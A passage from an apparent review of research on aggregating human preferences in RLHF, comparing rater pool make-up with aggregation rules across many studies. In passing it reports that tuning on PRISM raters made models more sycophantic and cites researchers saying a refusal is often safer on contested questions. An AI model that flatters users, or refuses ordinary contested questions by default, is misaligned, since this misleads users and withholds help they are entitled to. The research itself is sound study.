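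Raters' political differences carried over to the models more clearly in *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on US news about LGBTQ+ people. The researchers tuned separate models on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and independents, and had each model classify 50,000 new comments from each news channel. The three models still differed along party lines, though they agreed with one another more than raters of different parties did. Because the models shared a starting point, they already agreed on a good deal before tuning.

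### How far does the model move, and towards whom?

Experiments on language models with real raters mostly find modest shifts. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points between models tuned on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) took reward models already trained on general data and tuned them further on PRISM ratings from one country at a time. They did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and tested each model on people from the same country whose ratings they had left out of the tuning.

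The size of the gain depended on the starting model. An older and weaker reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, predicted 58.6% of the new raters' preferences before the extra tuning and 62.1% afterwards. A stronger one, Tülu 3, improved from 62.6% to 62.9%. The change also varied by country. With Tülu 3, accuracy rose by four points for New Zealand and fell by two for South Africa.

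Even the larger gain may have little to do with nationality. PRISM's raters judged short answers, often on controversial topics, and a reward model can learn from raters in any country how people in general judge such answers. To isolate the effect of nationality, Oh and colleagues would have needed to tune a model for Chile on the same number of ratings from, say, Canada. They did try keeping only the comparisons in which a country's raters disagreed with the starting model. Accuracy fell to 46.9% with the OpenAssistant model and 39.1% with Tülu 3, both worse than guessing. Raters in these countries evidently agree with the starting model far more often than they disagree, and some of the disagreements are probably noise.

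In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 raters from the original PRISM study returned two years later to talk with four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on its own preference data. Another was the same model after DPO on the pooled PRISM judgments. A third had also learned a separate adjustment for each rater, and a fourth received a written description of the user.

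When participants saw one answer from each model, they chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, Meta's original 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above Meta's original and the individually tuned model 5.8 points above it, so most of the gain came from learning what the whole group of raters had in common. This is some evidence that a single model need not serve everybody badly, although a model this small, with limited ratings per person, may not be able to learn much about individuals.

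It is less clear what the pooled model learned. Its first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for Meta's model, and people tend to prefer longer answers. Once Kirk and colleagues (2026) accounted for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. Tuning on the PRISM raters also made models more sycophantic (prone to flattery and agreement) and more inclined to act like a friend. Most raters share these tastes, so a different pool might have taught the model much the same things. No version was tuned on an equal number of judgments from other people, so the effect of the extra training can't be separated from the effect of the new raters.

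Where these experiments show a direction, the model moves towards the groups that gain influence in the pool. Making the pool representative would therefore move it towards groups that developers had under-recruited. Coyne notes that some people want minority groups to have influence even when they are too few to have it otherwise. A developer could arrange this by over-representing them, but ordinary tuning would require extreme weights. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference model, a group that makes up 10% of the population would have to supply about 44.5% of the judgments for its preferred answer to appear 10% of the time. A group of 30% would have to supply about 48% for its answer to appear 30% of the time. The right weight would also change from question to question, since people in the minority on one question are often in the majority on another.

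## Does changing only the aggregation rule help minorities?

With β at 0.1, reweighting can protect a small group only if its members supply nearly half of the judgments. A developer could instead keep the same raters and change how training handles their disagreements. The table compares several proposed rules, which have different aims, on the pool that splits 70/30 between a direct answer and a cautious one. The comparison assumes a neutral reference model, training that reaches its ideal end point, and equally strong preferences in both groups.

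| Aim of training | Majority users who get the answer they prefer | Minority users who do | All users who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score, β = 0.1 (standard tuning) | 99.98% | 0.02% | 70% |
| An answer that no rival beats by majority vote | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Answers in the same proportions as the raters' choices | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| The best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
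| A separate model for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When everyone gets the same model and preferences conflict, giving the minority its preferred answer more often means giving the majority its preferred answer less often. Because the majority is larger, fewer people overall get the answer they prefer. Preference-matching RLHF, which Xiao and colleagues tested, is designed to produce the outcome in the 70/30 row.

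### Training for the worst-off group

Much of the later work builds on *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which proves that a single reward model cannot fit groups with different preferences. The proof starts from the premise that a model fitted to the pooled judgments learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the judgments. If the 70/30 split arises because the majority always choose the direct answer and the minority never do, the pooled figure of 70% is 30 points from the majority's rate and 70 points from the minority's.

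The theorem shows that this error carries over to the tuned model. It gives a minimum for how much worse the shared model must be for a group than a model tuned for that group alone. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive, as its share of the judgments falls, and as β gets smaller.

The theorem often cited against standard aggregation includes pool composition as one of its terms. If the minority's share of the judgments rose from 30% to 60%, its distance from the pooled figure would fall from 70 points to 40. The theorem also applies to the majority, whose distance is smaller but not zero. No single model can match two models tuned separately for groups that want different things, so the researchers' own remedy cannot meet this benchmark either.

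Their remedy has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each rater to the one that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, then reassign the raters. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
3. Tune the policy. In each round, find the group whose reward model gives the policy's answers the lowest average score, and update the policy to raise that score.

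The clustering needs to know which judgments came from the same rater, but not the rater's age, politics or nationality.

In the first experiment, simulated raters judged film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. A majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. Both groups were easy to satisfy at once, because the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment. The experiment shows that a single reward can neglect a minority preference even when satisfying it would not make the majority worse off, but it does not test the rule on preferences that conflict.

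The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the rater. The researchers set up three pairs of groups with different preferences and trained ordinary reward models on various mixes of the two groups in each pair. They then tuned models and used GPT-4 to compare the tuned models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives reward accuracy for one pair and win rates averaged over all three.

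| Rule and mix of raters | Reward accuracy: larger group | Reward accuracy: smaller group | Win rate: larger group | Win rate: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Worst-off rule, 1 to 1 | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

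The smaller group did badly under a single reward, even when it was outnumbered only 2 to 1, but most of the rows differ only in who the raters were. Moving from a 10 to 1 mix of raters to an even one, with the rule unchanged, raised the smaller group's win rate by 7.5 points. Changing the rule raised it by another 4.3 points, and the larger group did slightly better too. This second step is the only comparison of two rules on the same mix of raters. With 50 prompts for each pair, any one win rate could be off by 14 points, so neither gain is certain, although both appeared in all three pairs.

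### Who counts as worst off?

Finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores across groups, but raters' choices don't provide a common scale. A Bradley-Terry fit determines only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, but can change which group counts as worst off.

Suppose the majority's reward model puts the direct answer 2 points above the cautious one, and the minority's puts the cautious answer 4 points above the direct one. The worst-off rule then gives a different result for each choice of zero, ignoring the pull towards the reference model:

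| Where each group's scale has its zero | Share of direct answers |
|---|---|
| At the answer the group likes less | 67% |
| Halfway between the two answers | 50% |
| At the answer the group likes more | 33% |

All three choices of zero fit the raters' judgments equally well. The minority has the stronger preference here, and the developer's choice of zero determines whether this preference gives it more or less of the output.

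The rule also ignores group size. If the people who like caveats made up 1% of raters instead of 30%, the table would be the same. A group that dislikes every answer would stay the worst off throughout training and determine every update, so a few extreme raters who form their own cluster could control the model.

Raters might exaggerate on purpose. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to online reviews, where people give extreme ratings to pull the average towards their own view. The paper proposes a system of charges under which each rater does best by answering honestly, but raters must give a probability for every candidate answer, which is much more work than picking the better of two.

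Some rules fall between averaging all groups' scores and counting only the worst-off group's. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places the worst-off rule at one extreme of a family with an adjustable parameter, p. The power mean, a standard family of averages, illustrates the idea. Suppose one model gives two groups scores of 8 and 2, and another gives both groups 4. The first model scores higher on the ordinary average (p = 1), by 5 to 4. The second scores higher on the harmonic mean (p = −1), by 4 to 3.2, and under the worst-off rule (p = −∞), by 4 to 2. A developer can choose any value of p in between, but has to justify the choice on moral grounds because it can't be determined from the data.

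*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) tested a related rule on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, using the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes survey. The rule adjusted each group's weight according to how well the model had matched that group so far. It scored highest on fairness among the rules tested, and its overall match to the groups was competitive. The study cautions that these survey groups may be unusually easy to reconcile. The rule changes aggregation rather than pool composition, because its weights respond to the model's results and do not aim at a target population.

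### A separate reward for each cluster

In their method, Preference-Aware RLHF, Gopinadh and colleagues also split raters into clusters with separate reward models, but they do not combine the rewards into one policy. They simulated three groups of 20 raters. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Each rater followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons in total on 20 prompts.

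The method describes each rater by the average content and length of the answers they chose, then sorts raters into three clusters. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers tested the reward models on raters left out of training.

| Group | One reward model | One reward model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
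| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The paper's labels are misleading because no group was a majority: all three had 20 raters who made about the same number of judgments. When one group wants short answers and another wants long ones, their choices largely cancel out in a shared reward model. The experiment therefore shows interference between groups, but provides little evidence about the effect of a numerical majority.

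The shared reward model was also a weak baseline, since it scored 46.9%, no better than guessing. It had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons, so it could easily have overfitted. A better-designed single reward model might have learned the preferences that the three groups shared.

Gopinadh and colleagues showed that clustered rewards predict each group's choices better, but they did not tune a language model, and their result does not settle what a chatbot should say to a mixed public. To give each group its own answer, a developer would need enough of a user's past choices to place that user in a cluster.

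### Rewards that record disagreement

The team that proved the Borda theorem proposed keeping one reward model but having it return a spread of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that raters prefer A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides raters gets a large σ. Cautious optimisation then marks answers down for having a wide spread, so the model avoids contested ones.

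They tested this on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the ordinary reward model had preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts. With caution, the rate fell to 20.3% for the mean-and-deviation version and 13.4% for a version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. Without caution, both were worse than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to about 66%.

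The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. For the mean-and-deviation model, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, but 89% on the helpfulness half alone and 77% on the harmlessness half alone.

But the test mixed two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, so it is indirect evidence about minorities. Some arithmetic suggests that a cautious aggregation rule would help some minorities and harm others. Suppose a joke gives 80% of users 3 units of utility and takes 10 units from the other 20%. Its average is +0.4 and its standard deviation is 5.2. A rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the average would drop the joke, which protects the people it hurts.

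When 20% of students are low-income, the Pell Grant information has an average utility of +1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The same rule would therefore drop it too, and low-income students would lose advice they need. A cautious rule protects people from answers they hate, but it doesn't help them get answers that they love and others mildly dislike.

### Sets of rewards that match the pool's splits

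Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of weighted rewards. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the rewards that prefer A equals the share of raters who prefer A. If raters split 70/30, a reward with weight 0.7 could prefer the direct answer and another with weight 0.3 the cautious one. The method needs several judgments per pair, but no rater identifiers or predefined groups.

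Training adds one reward at a time and adjusts the weights after each addition. The first reward is fitted to the raters' proportions, and each later one to the remaining error. The researchers prove that the number of rewards needed for a given average squared error grows only in proportion to one divided by that error, so a small set can be enough.

One study built sets of up to eight rewards from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and compared them with the lowest possible error for a single reward that always sides with the majority. When raters split 70/30 on a pair, that single reward predicts 100% support for the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of 0.09. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four rewards were enough to get below the single reward's lowest possible error on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six.

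This comparison favours the sets, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict 70% through the size of its score gap. The limit fairly represents what happens when a small β turns any gap into a near-certain choice. The rewards differed from one another. When the researchers used those trained on MultiPref to rank the same 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. The researchers did not tune a policy on each reward.

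Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use such a set. The system could show the user several answers or merge them into one, pick the reward closest to the user's stated preferences, or choose a reward at random according to its weight. The random method gives minority answers in proportion to their support, including answers that most people reject. If 5% of raters favour an answer that the other 95% find offensive, about one reply in twenty will offend nearly everyone. For highly contested questions, the researchers say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

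They also prove that a calibrated set doesn't need many extreme rewards, meaning ones that disagree with a random rater much more often than the best possible reward does. But the guarantee is weak when raters disagree a lot. To limit extreme rewards to half of the set's weight, the cut-off for counting as extreme has to be at least three times the lowest possible rate of disagreement. On MultiPref, the majority's share averages 63%, so the lowest possible rate is about 37%. Three times that is more than 100%, so no reward could count as extreme.

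A set of rewards can match the split on every question without any reward in it representing a real person. Suppose 30% of raters dissent on each of two questions. They could be the same people both times, or two separate groups. The splits would be identical, so a set calibrated to them could fit either case. If the same people dissented both times, the set might contain no reward that matches their preferences on both questions.

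*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proposes stronger requirements for the related task of summarising many rankings with a few. For example, if everyone in a group ranks the same options above the rest, the summary must reflect that shared preference. This requirement needs whole rankings, which anonymous comparisons do not supply.

### Majority winners and the average user

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats by majority vote, on average. It is also the best strategy in a game where two players each choose an answer, and the player whose answer more raters prefer gains the margin of preference. Nash learning from human feedback, a family of tuning methods, trains a language model towards this strategy from raters' comparisons, without a reward model.

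Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared one such method with ordinary RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons. For the five people, three of whom put blue first, RLHF gave red almost every time and the lottery method gave blue. When three people's preferences formed a cycle, so that each colour beat one rival and lost to the other, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green although nothing in the data favoured it.

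If one answer beats every other by majority vote, a maximal lottery gives that answer a probability of one, even if the margin is 51 to 49. The rule spreads probability over several answers only when no such winner exists.

Changing only the aggregation rule does help the average user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure tuning methods by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could give users to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get on average half the utility they could have had.

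They assume that each rater's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the score gap between two answers is s times the difference in utility. The larger s is, the more reliably raters choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is unrelated to the β of policy tuning.) If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

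(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

Maximal lotteries reach this limit exactly. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion is at most the square of it.

| s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (maximal lottery) | Proven guarantee for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

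The Borda count's true worst case may be better than the last column shows, but for large s it is at least about s, which is twice the best possible value.

More reliable raters make the guarantees worse because mistakes carry information about how strongly raters feel, since people who barely care choose almost at random. When raters nearly always pick the answer they value more, that information disappears.

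The proof of the limit uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose 20% of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With s = 5, the first group chooses A over another answer 99.3% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. A's average utility is about 0.20 and each other answer's is 0.08, but the recorded choices do not reveal this difference, so changing the rule cannot help this minority. A developer would need more information, such as several comparisons from each rater, which could reveal who keeps choosing A.

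RLHF's distortion can get much worse when tuning has to stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which it grows exponentially with s. In that case, nearly all the comparisons involve a third answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but is inaccurate on the two answers available to the tuned model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares each permitted policy with the others.

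The case depends on raters seeing answers very different from those the model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study that mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, for a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores, and call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) likewise predicts that the Borda count will do better when the mismatch is small.

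Low distortion doesn't guarantee that a minority does well, because a model can improve the average while making a small group worse off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines each participant's losses.

### Different answers for different people

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure distortion separately for each group. Their method learns a distribution over answers for every group, and someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those distributions. They prove that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the limits on tuning allow it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the level of its best single distribution.

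They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups were based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, plus one group of everybody. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group was. In a second test, an AI model playing various people rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion for whichever group fared worst.

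| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate distributions for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one distribution for everybody | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one distribution for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, each option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the aggregation rule can help groups without changing the raters, since the first two rows use the same algorithm and the same people. In the coffee column, both methods that served everyone the same distribution raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group would have been more satisfied with a coffee picked at random.

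The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a sample of the ratings, and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes. Their experiments involved choosing among four coffees or six fixed answers, not tuning a language model. The method helps only if groups predict what their members like, so someone whose tastes differ from those of every group they belong to gains little.

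A model can go further and learn a reward for each person. Individuals rarely supply enough judgments to train a reward model from scratch, so Park and colleagues use all raters' data to learn a short list of features that matter to people, then use each person's own data to learn how much weight that person gives each feature. They prove that this works when people's weights are varied enough to reveal every feature. If there is still too little data for each person, they group people into clusters, which makes the estimates more stable but less personal.

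Gârbacea argues that personalisation serves minorities better without harming the majority. She cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for adapting to individual users. But when PRISM's raters returned to compare models, they chose the individually tuned one only slightly more often than the pooled one.

Personalisation gives up the common model, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Gârbacea accepts that this can trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their current values and make psychological manipulation easier. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of rewards small partly to avoid echo chambers. Gârbacea proposes safety rules that apply to everyone, with personal variation within them. Developers would still need an aggregation rule to set these shared limits, because people disagree about safety as well as style.

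## What happens when one study varies both the raters and the rule?

Ali and colleagues come closest to measuring the effects of the raters and the rule on one scale. They changed the raters in one experiment and the handling of disagreement in another, using the same collection of ratings, tuning method and measure of toxicity in both. They found gaps of a few points between models tuned on ratings from contrasting groups.

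### The ratings

The study recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, 563 in the US and 525 in Germany (the rest didn't give a country). The prompts were about gender and often hostile. One asked why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. An open model without safety filtering wrote the answers and was sometimes told to answer, for example, as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

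Each participant read five answers from a set of 1,761 and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness (how well the answer recognises the user's feelings), sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, with an average of 3.1 raters per answer.

Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. The rate was similar for every quality, from 84.5% for sensitivity to 86.2% for helpfulness. But any difference counted, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so the figure is weak evidence of how often people held opposite views. Of the answers rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated as toxic.

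### Changing the raters

In the experiment on composition, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used DPO to tune a separate model on each group's ratings, keeping every rating. They did this for seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, most of them versions without the usual safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

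| Raters compared | Quality rated and scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White raters' ratings |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of raters did affect the models. The raters' own ratings differed only modestly. The paper reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above a given point on the scale, a man would have a 45% chance.

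Such a difference need not change a tuned model. DPO learns from which of two answers was rated better, so a group that rates every answer slightly lower for toxicity can still rank the answers in the same order. The gap between the models must have another cause, such as the groups ranking the answers differently or giving different numbers of ties.

The gap could also come from chance. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which cover at most 690 of the 1,761 answers, and the matching set of White raters' judgments would have covered a partly different selection. Ali and colleagues point out that the effects were consistent across all seven models, but each group's seven models learned from the same ratings, so any quirk in those ratings would show up in all of them. Tuning models on two random groups of raters of the same size would have shown how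 large a gap chance alone produces.

### Changing the rule

In the experiment on disagreement, Ali and colleagues turned toxicity ratings from the whole pool into training data in five ways. The last column gives the fall in toxicity compared with the untuned models.

| Rule | What happens to the ratings of one answer | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Each rating counts separately | 0.242 |
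| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| One rater | One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | The answer stays only if every rater gave the same rating | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings instead of taking a majority vote was worth 0.084, which is 2.4 times the gender effect of 0.035. The comparison is also generous to composition, because the gender effect is the gap between an all-female and an all-male pool. If the effect grew in proportion to the mix, a developer who went from 60% men to an even split would lower toxicity by only 0.0035, a twenty-fourth of the gain from changing the rule. (The emotional awareness results can't join this comparison, since the experiment on rules scored only toxicity.)

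On these figures, the aggregation rule matters much more than the make-up of the rater pool, which is step (c) of the case against aggregation. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment.

### What the toxicity scores measure

The outcome was toxicity as judged by a language model, and no group of participants said whether the tuned models suited them. A rule could therefore have scored well by making the model less toxic, even if it ignored one group's opinions completely.

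The models also answered at a temperature of zero, so each always gave its most likely answer, and the evaluation could not distinguish a policy that kept a 30% chance of the minority's answer from one that had lost it. All five versions used DPO and differed only in how ratings became labels. The experiment did not vary β, which in theory does the most to turn a 70/30 split into near-certainty.

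The rules also differ in how much data they use. Using one rater per answer treats each rating the same way as keeping them all and, on average, leaves the make-up of the pool unchanged, but it uses only about a third as many ratings. It did worse than keeping all the ratings by 0.096, a larger gap than the 0.084 between keeping them all and majority voting. A developer could therefore lose as much by collecting fewer ratings as by choosing the majority rule.

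The extended version of the paper describes how the researchers turned ratings into training pairs, but doesn't give the number of pairs under each rule. Each pair was two answers to the same prompt, and the participants' ratings determined which was preferred. If three people rated each answer, a rule that combines each answer's ratings into one label would give at most one pair for those two answers, while comparing every rating of one with every rating of the other could give nine.

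Raters agreed exactly on about 15% of answers, or roughly 260, so requiring full consensus was bound to leave very little data. If both answers in a pair had to meet this requirement, and did so independently, only about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. The weak result for consensus is what one would expect from so little data, whatever happened to minority views.

Averaging and majority voting both reduce each answer to one label, so differences in the amount of data matter less when comparing them. Averaging beat majority voting by 0.071 and did almost as well as keeping every rating. This counts against the idea that averaging makes models worse by silencing minorities, because averaging merges opinions more thoroughly than any other rule in the experiment. If one person rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, a rating neither of them gave.

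A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels random errors. Suppose that three raters score each answer, that all raters share the same opinion, that one answer is truly one point more toxic than the other, and that each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. We can then round the ratings to whole points, leave out ties, and calculate how often each rule puts the two answers in the right order.

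| Rule | Right order, if raters only make random errors | Measured fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 81% | 0.146 |
| Majority vote | 83% | 0.158 |
| Average | 94% | 0.229 |

Majority voting barely improves on a single rater because people rarely pick the same point on a five-point scale. Whenever two raters disagree, or three pick three different points, the vote is tied and the winner is chosen at random. The calculation reproduces the pattern in the results without anybody holding a minority view, but it doesn't show that the real raters shared the same view.

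Two other experiments in the same paper suggest that the toxicity score partly reflects how much a model learned from human judgments of any kind. When the researchers tuned models only on ratings of emotional awareness, toxicity fell by about 0.146, or 60% of the fall from tuning on toxicity ratings. When they reduced the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped neutral ratings, the fall in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. That 0.044 loss is larger than the gender effect, though the raters were the same people and the researchers kept every remaining rating.

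### Demographic groups as stand-ins for preferences

The experiment may also understate how much the raters matter. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. Raters within each group often disagreed, so replacing men with women, for example, replaced one mixture of opinions with a similar one.

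Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer one answer to another. Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one raises support for that answer by 10 points. Sorting the same people by preference instead of gender would give one pool with 100% support and another with none. In this example, a developer who selects raters only by gender can't build a pool whose preferences are far from evenly split.

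Other studies also find that demographic groups differ little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better course of action in everyday scenarios, and all demographic groups had a similar average tendency to pick actions showing a given trait. Groups with similar averages could still differ on particular scenarios. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) finds that the amount of disagreement about a text is by far the strongest predictor of whether a language model's label matches a given person's, in an analysis that also includes the person's gender, race and education.

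Ali and colleagues collected only about three ratings per answer and no repeat ratings, so we can't tell from their data whether people within a group disagreed out of conviction or carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* has the same limitation, with three raters per post.

### An experiment that crosses the two

Ali and colleagues kept every rating when they varied the raters, and used the full pool of raters when they varied the rule. Their results therefore can't show whether the gender effect would shrink, grow or vanish under majority voting.

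To find out whether the raters or the rule matters more, researchers could tune a model for every combination of several pools and several rules. One version of the experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose questions on which the target population splits about 70/30, and ask people the same questions on two different days. Define the two groups by the preferences that people repeat, without using demographics.
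2. Build three pools in which the minority supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the judgments.
3. For each pool, tune models under four rules: majority labels with β = 0.1, every judgment with β = 0.1, every judgment with β = 1, and the worst-off-group rule from MaxMin-RLHF. This gives twelve models, all from the same starting model.
4. Sample several answers from each model per question. Measure how often each group's preferred answer appears, and have people from each group who took no part in the training judge the answers.
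5. Repeat the tuning with new draws of raters from the same groups, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Researchers would have to decide whether to give every rule the same number of training pairs or the same number of judgments. A majority label takes three judgments, so with equal pairs, majority voting would need three times as many judgments as a rule that uses one per pair. Equal judgments would be closer to the choice developers face, but would leave majority voting with fewer training pairs. Running both versions would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the amount of data, which Ali and colleagues' results combine.

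If increasing the minority's share of the pool improved its results by about the same amount under every rule, composition would matter independently of the rule. If the results improved only when the rule changed, step (c) would hold. The formula linking pool share to output share predicts a mixture of the two, in which composition matters under β = 1 but, under β = 0.1, only once the pool is almost evenly split.

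A study that varies both the raters and the rule needs to score each group separately, because pooled scores would favour models that neglect the minority. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether a language model can stand in for human raters, includes a simulation of ten raters in two groups, split from nine and one to five and five. A model that ignored the smaller group could pass the test, even if it was somewhat noisier than the people it replaced, because it agreed with most raters more often than a randomly chosen rater did. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed.

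Overall scores can also hide large changes in individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers, to compare how the two kinds of rater would rank six models. Crowdworkers and experts favoured opposite answers on 29.8% of items, though some of that is chance because each group had only two raters per item. The study also tried five rules for choosing the label when raters of the same kind disagreed. Under four of them, the crowdworkers and the experts ranked the six models identically. A study that varied both raters and rules but reported only the best model could therefore make both seem to matter little.

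The experiment is affordable for a large developer. Researchers need about 1,600 judgments per model from each group to reliably detect a five-point difference between two models' win rates, or 38,400 for twelve models and two groups. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000, or $1.10 for each answer they read. At that rate, judging 38,400 pairs of answers would cost about $84,000, excluding training judgments and any repeat runs.

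### Who has come close

No published study appears to have varied both the rater pool and the aggregation rule with human raters. Gopinadh and colleagues compared two rules and scored each group separately, but their three simulated groups were the same size throughout. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the mix of simulated raters under a single reward model, but reported results for their worst-off-group rule only for an even mix.

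The closest study is *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which varies both the minority's share of the data and the rule, and scores the minority separately. It compares MaxMin-RLHF with a rule that lets the groups' separate reward models share what they learn about answers in general, so a small group benefits from the larger group's data. On a film-review task, the minority's average score at its smallest and largest shares of the data can be calculated from the reported percentages.

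| Rule | Minority supplies 1% | Minority supplies 20% | Gain from the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| SharedRep-RLHF | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Gain from the better rule | 0.10 | 0.05 | |

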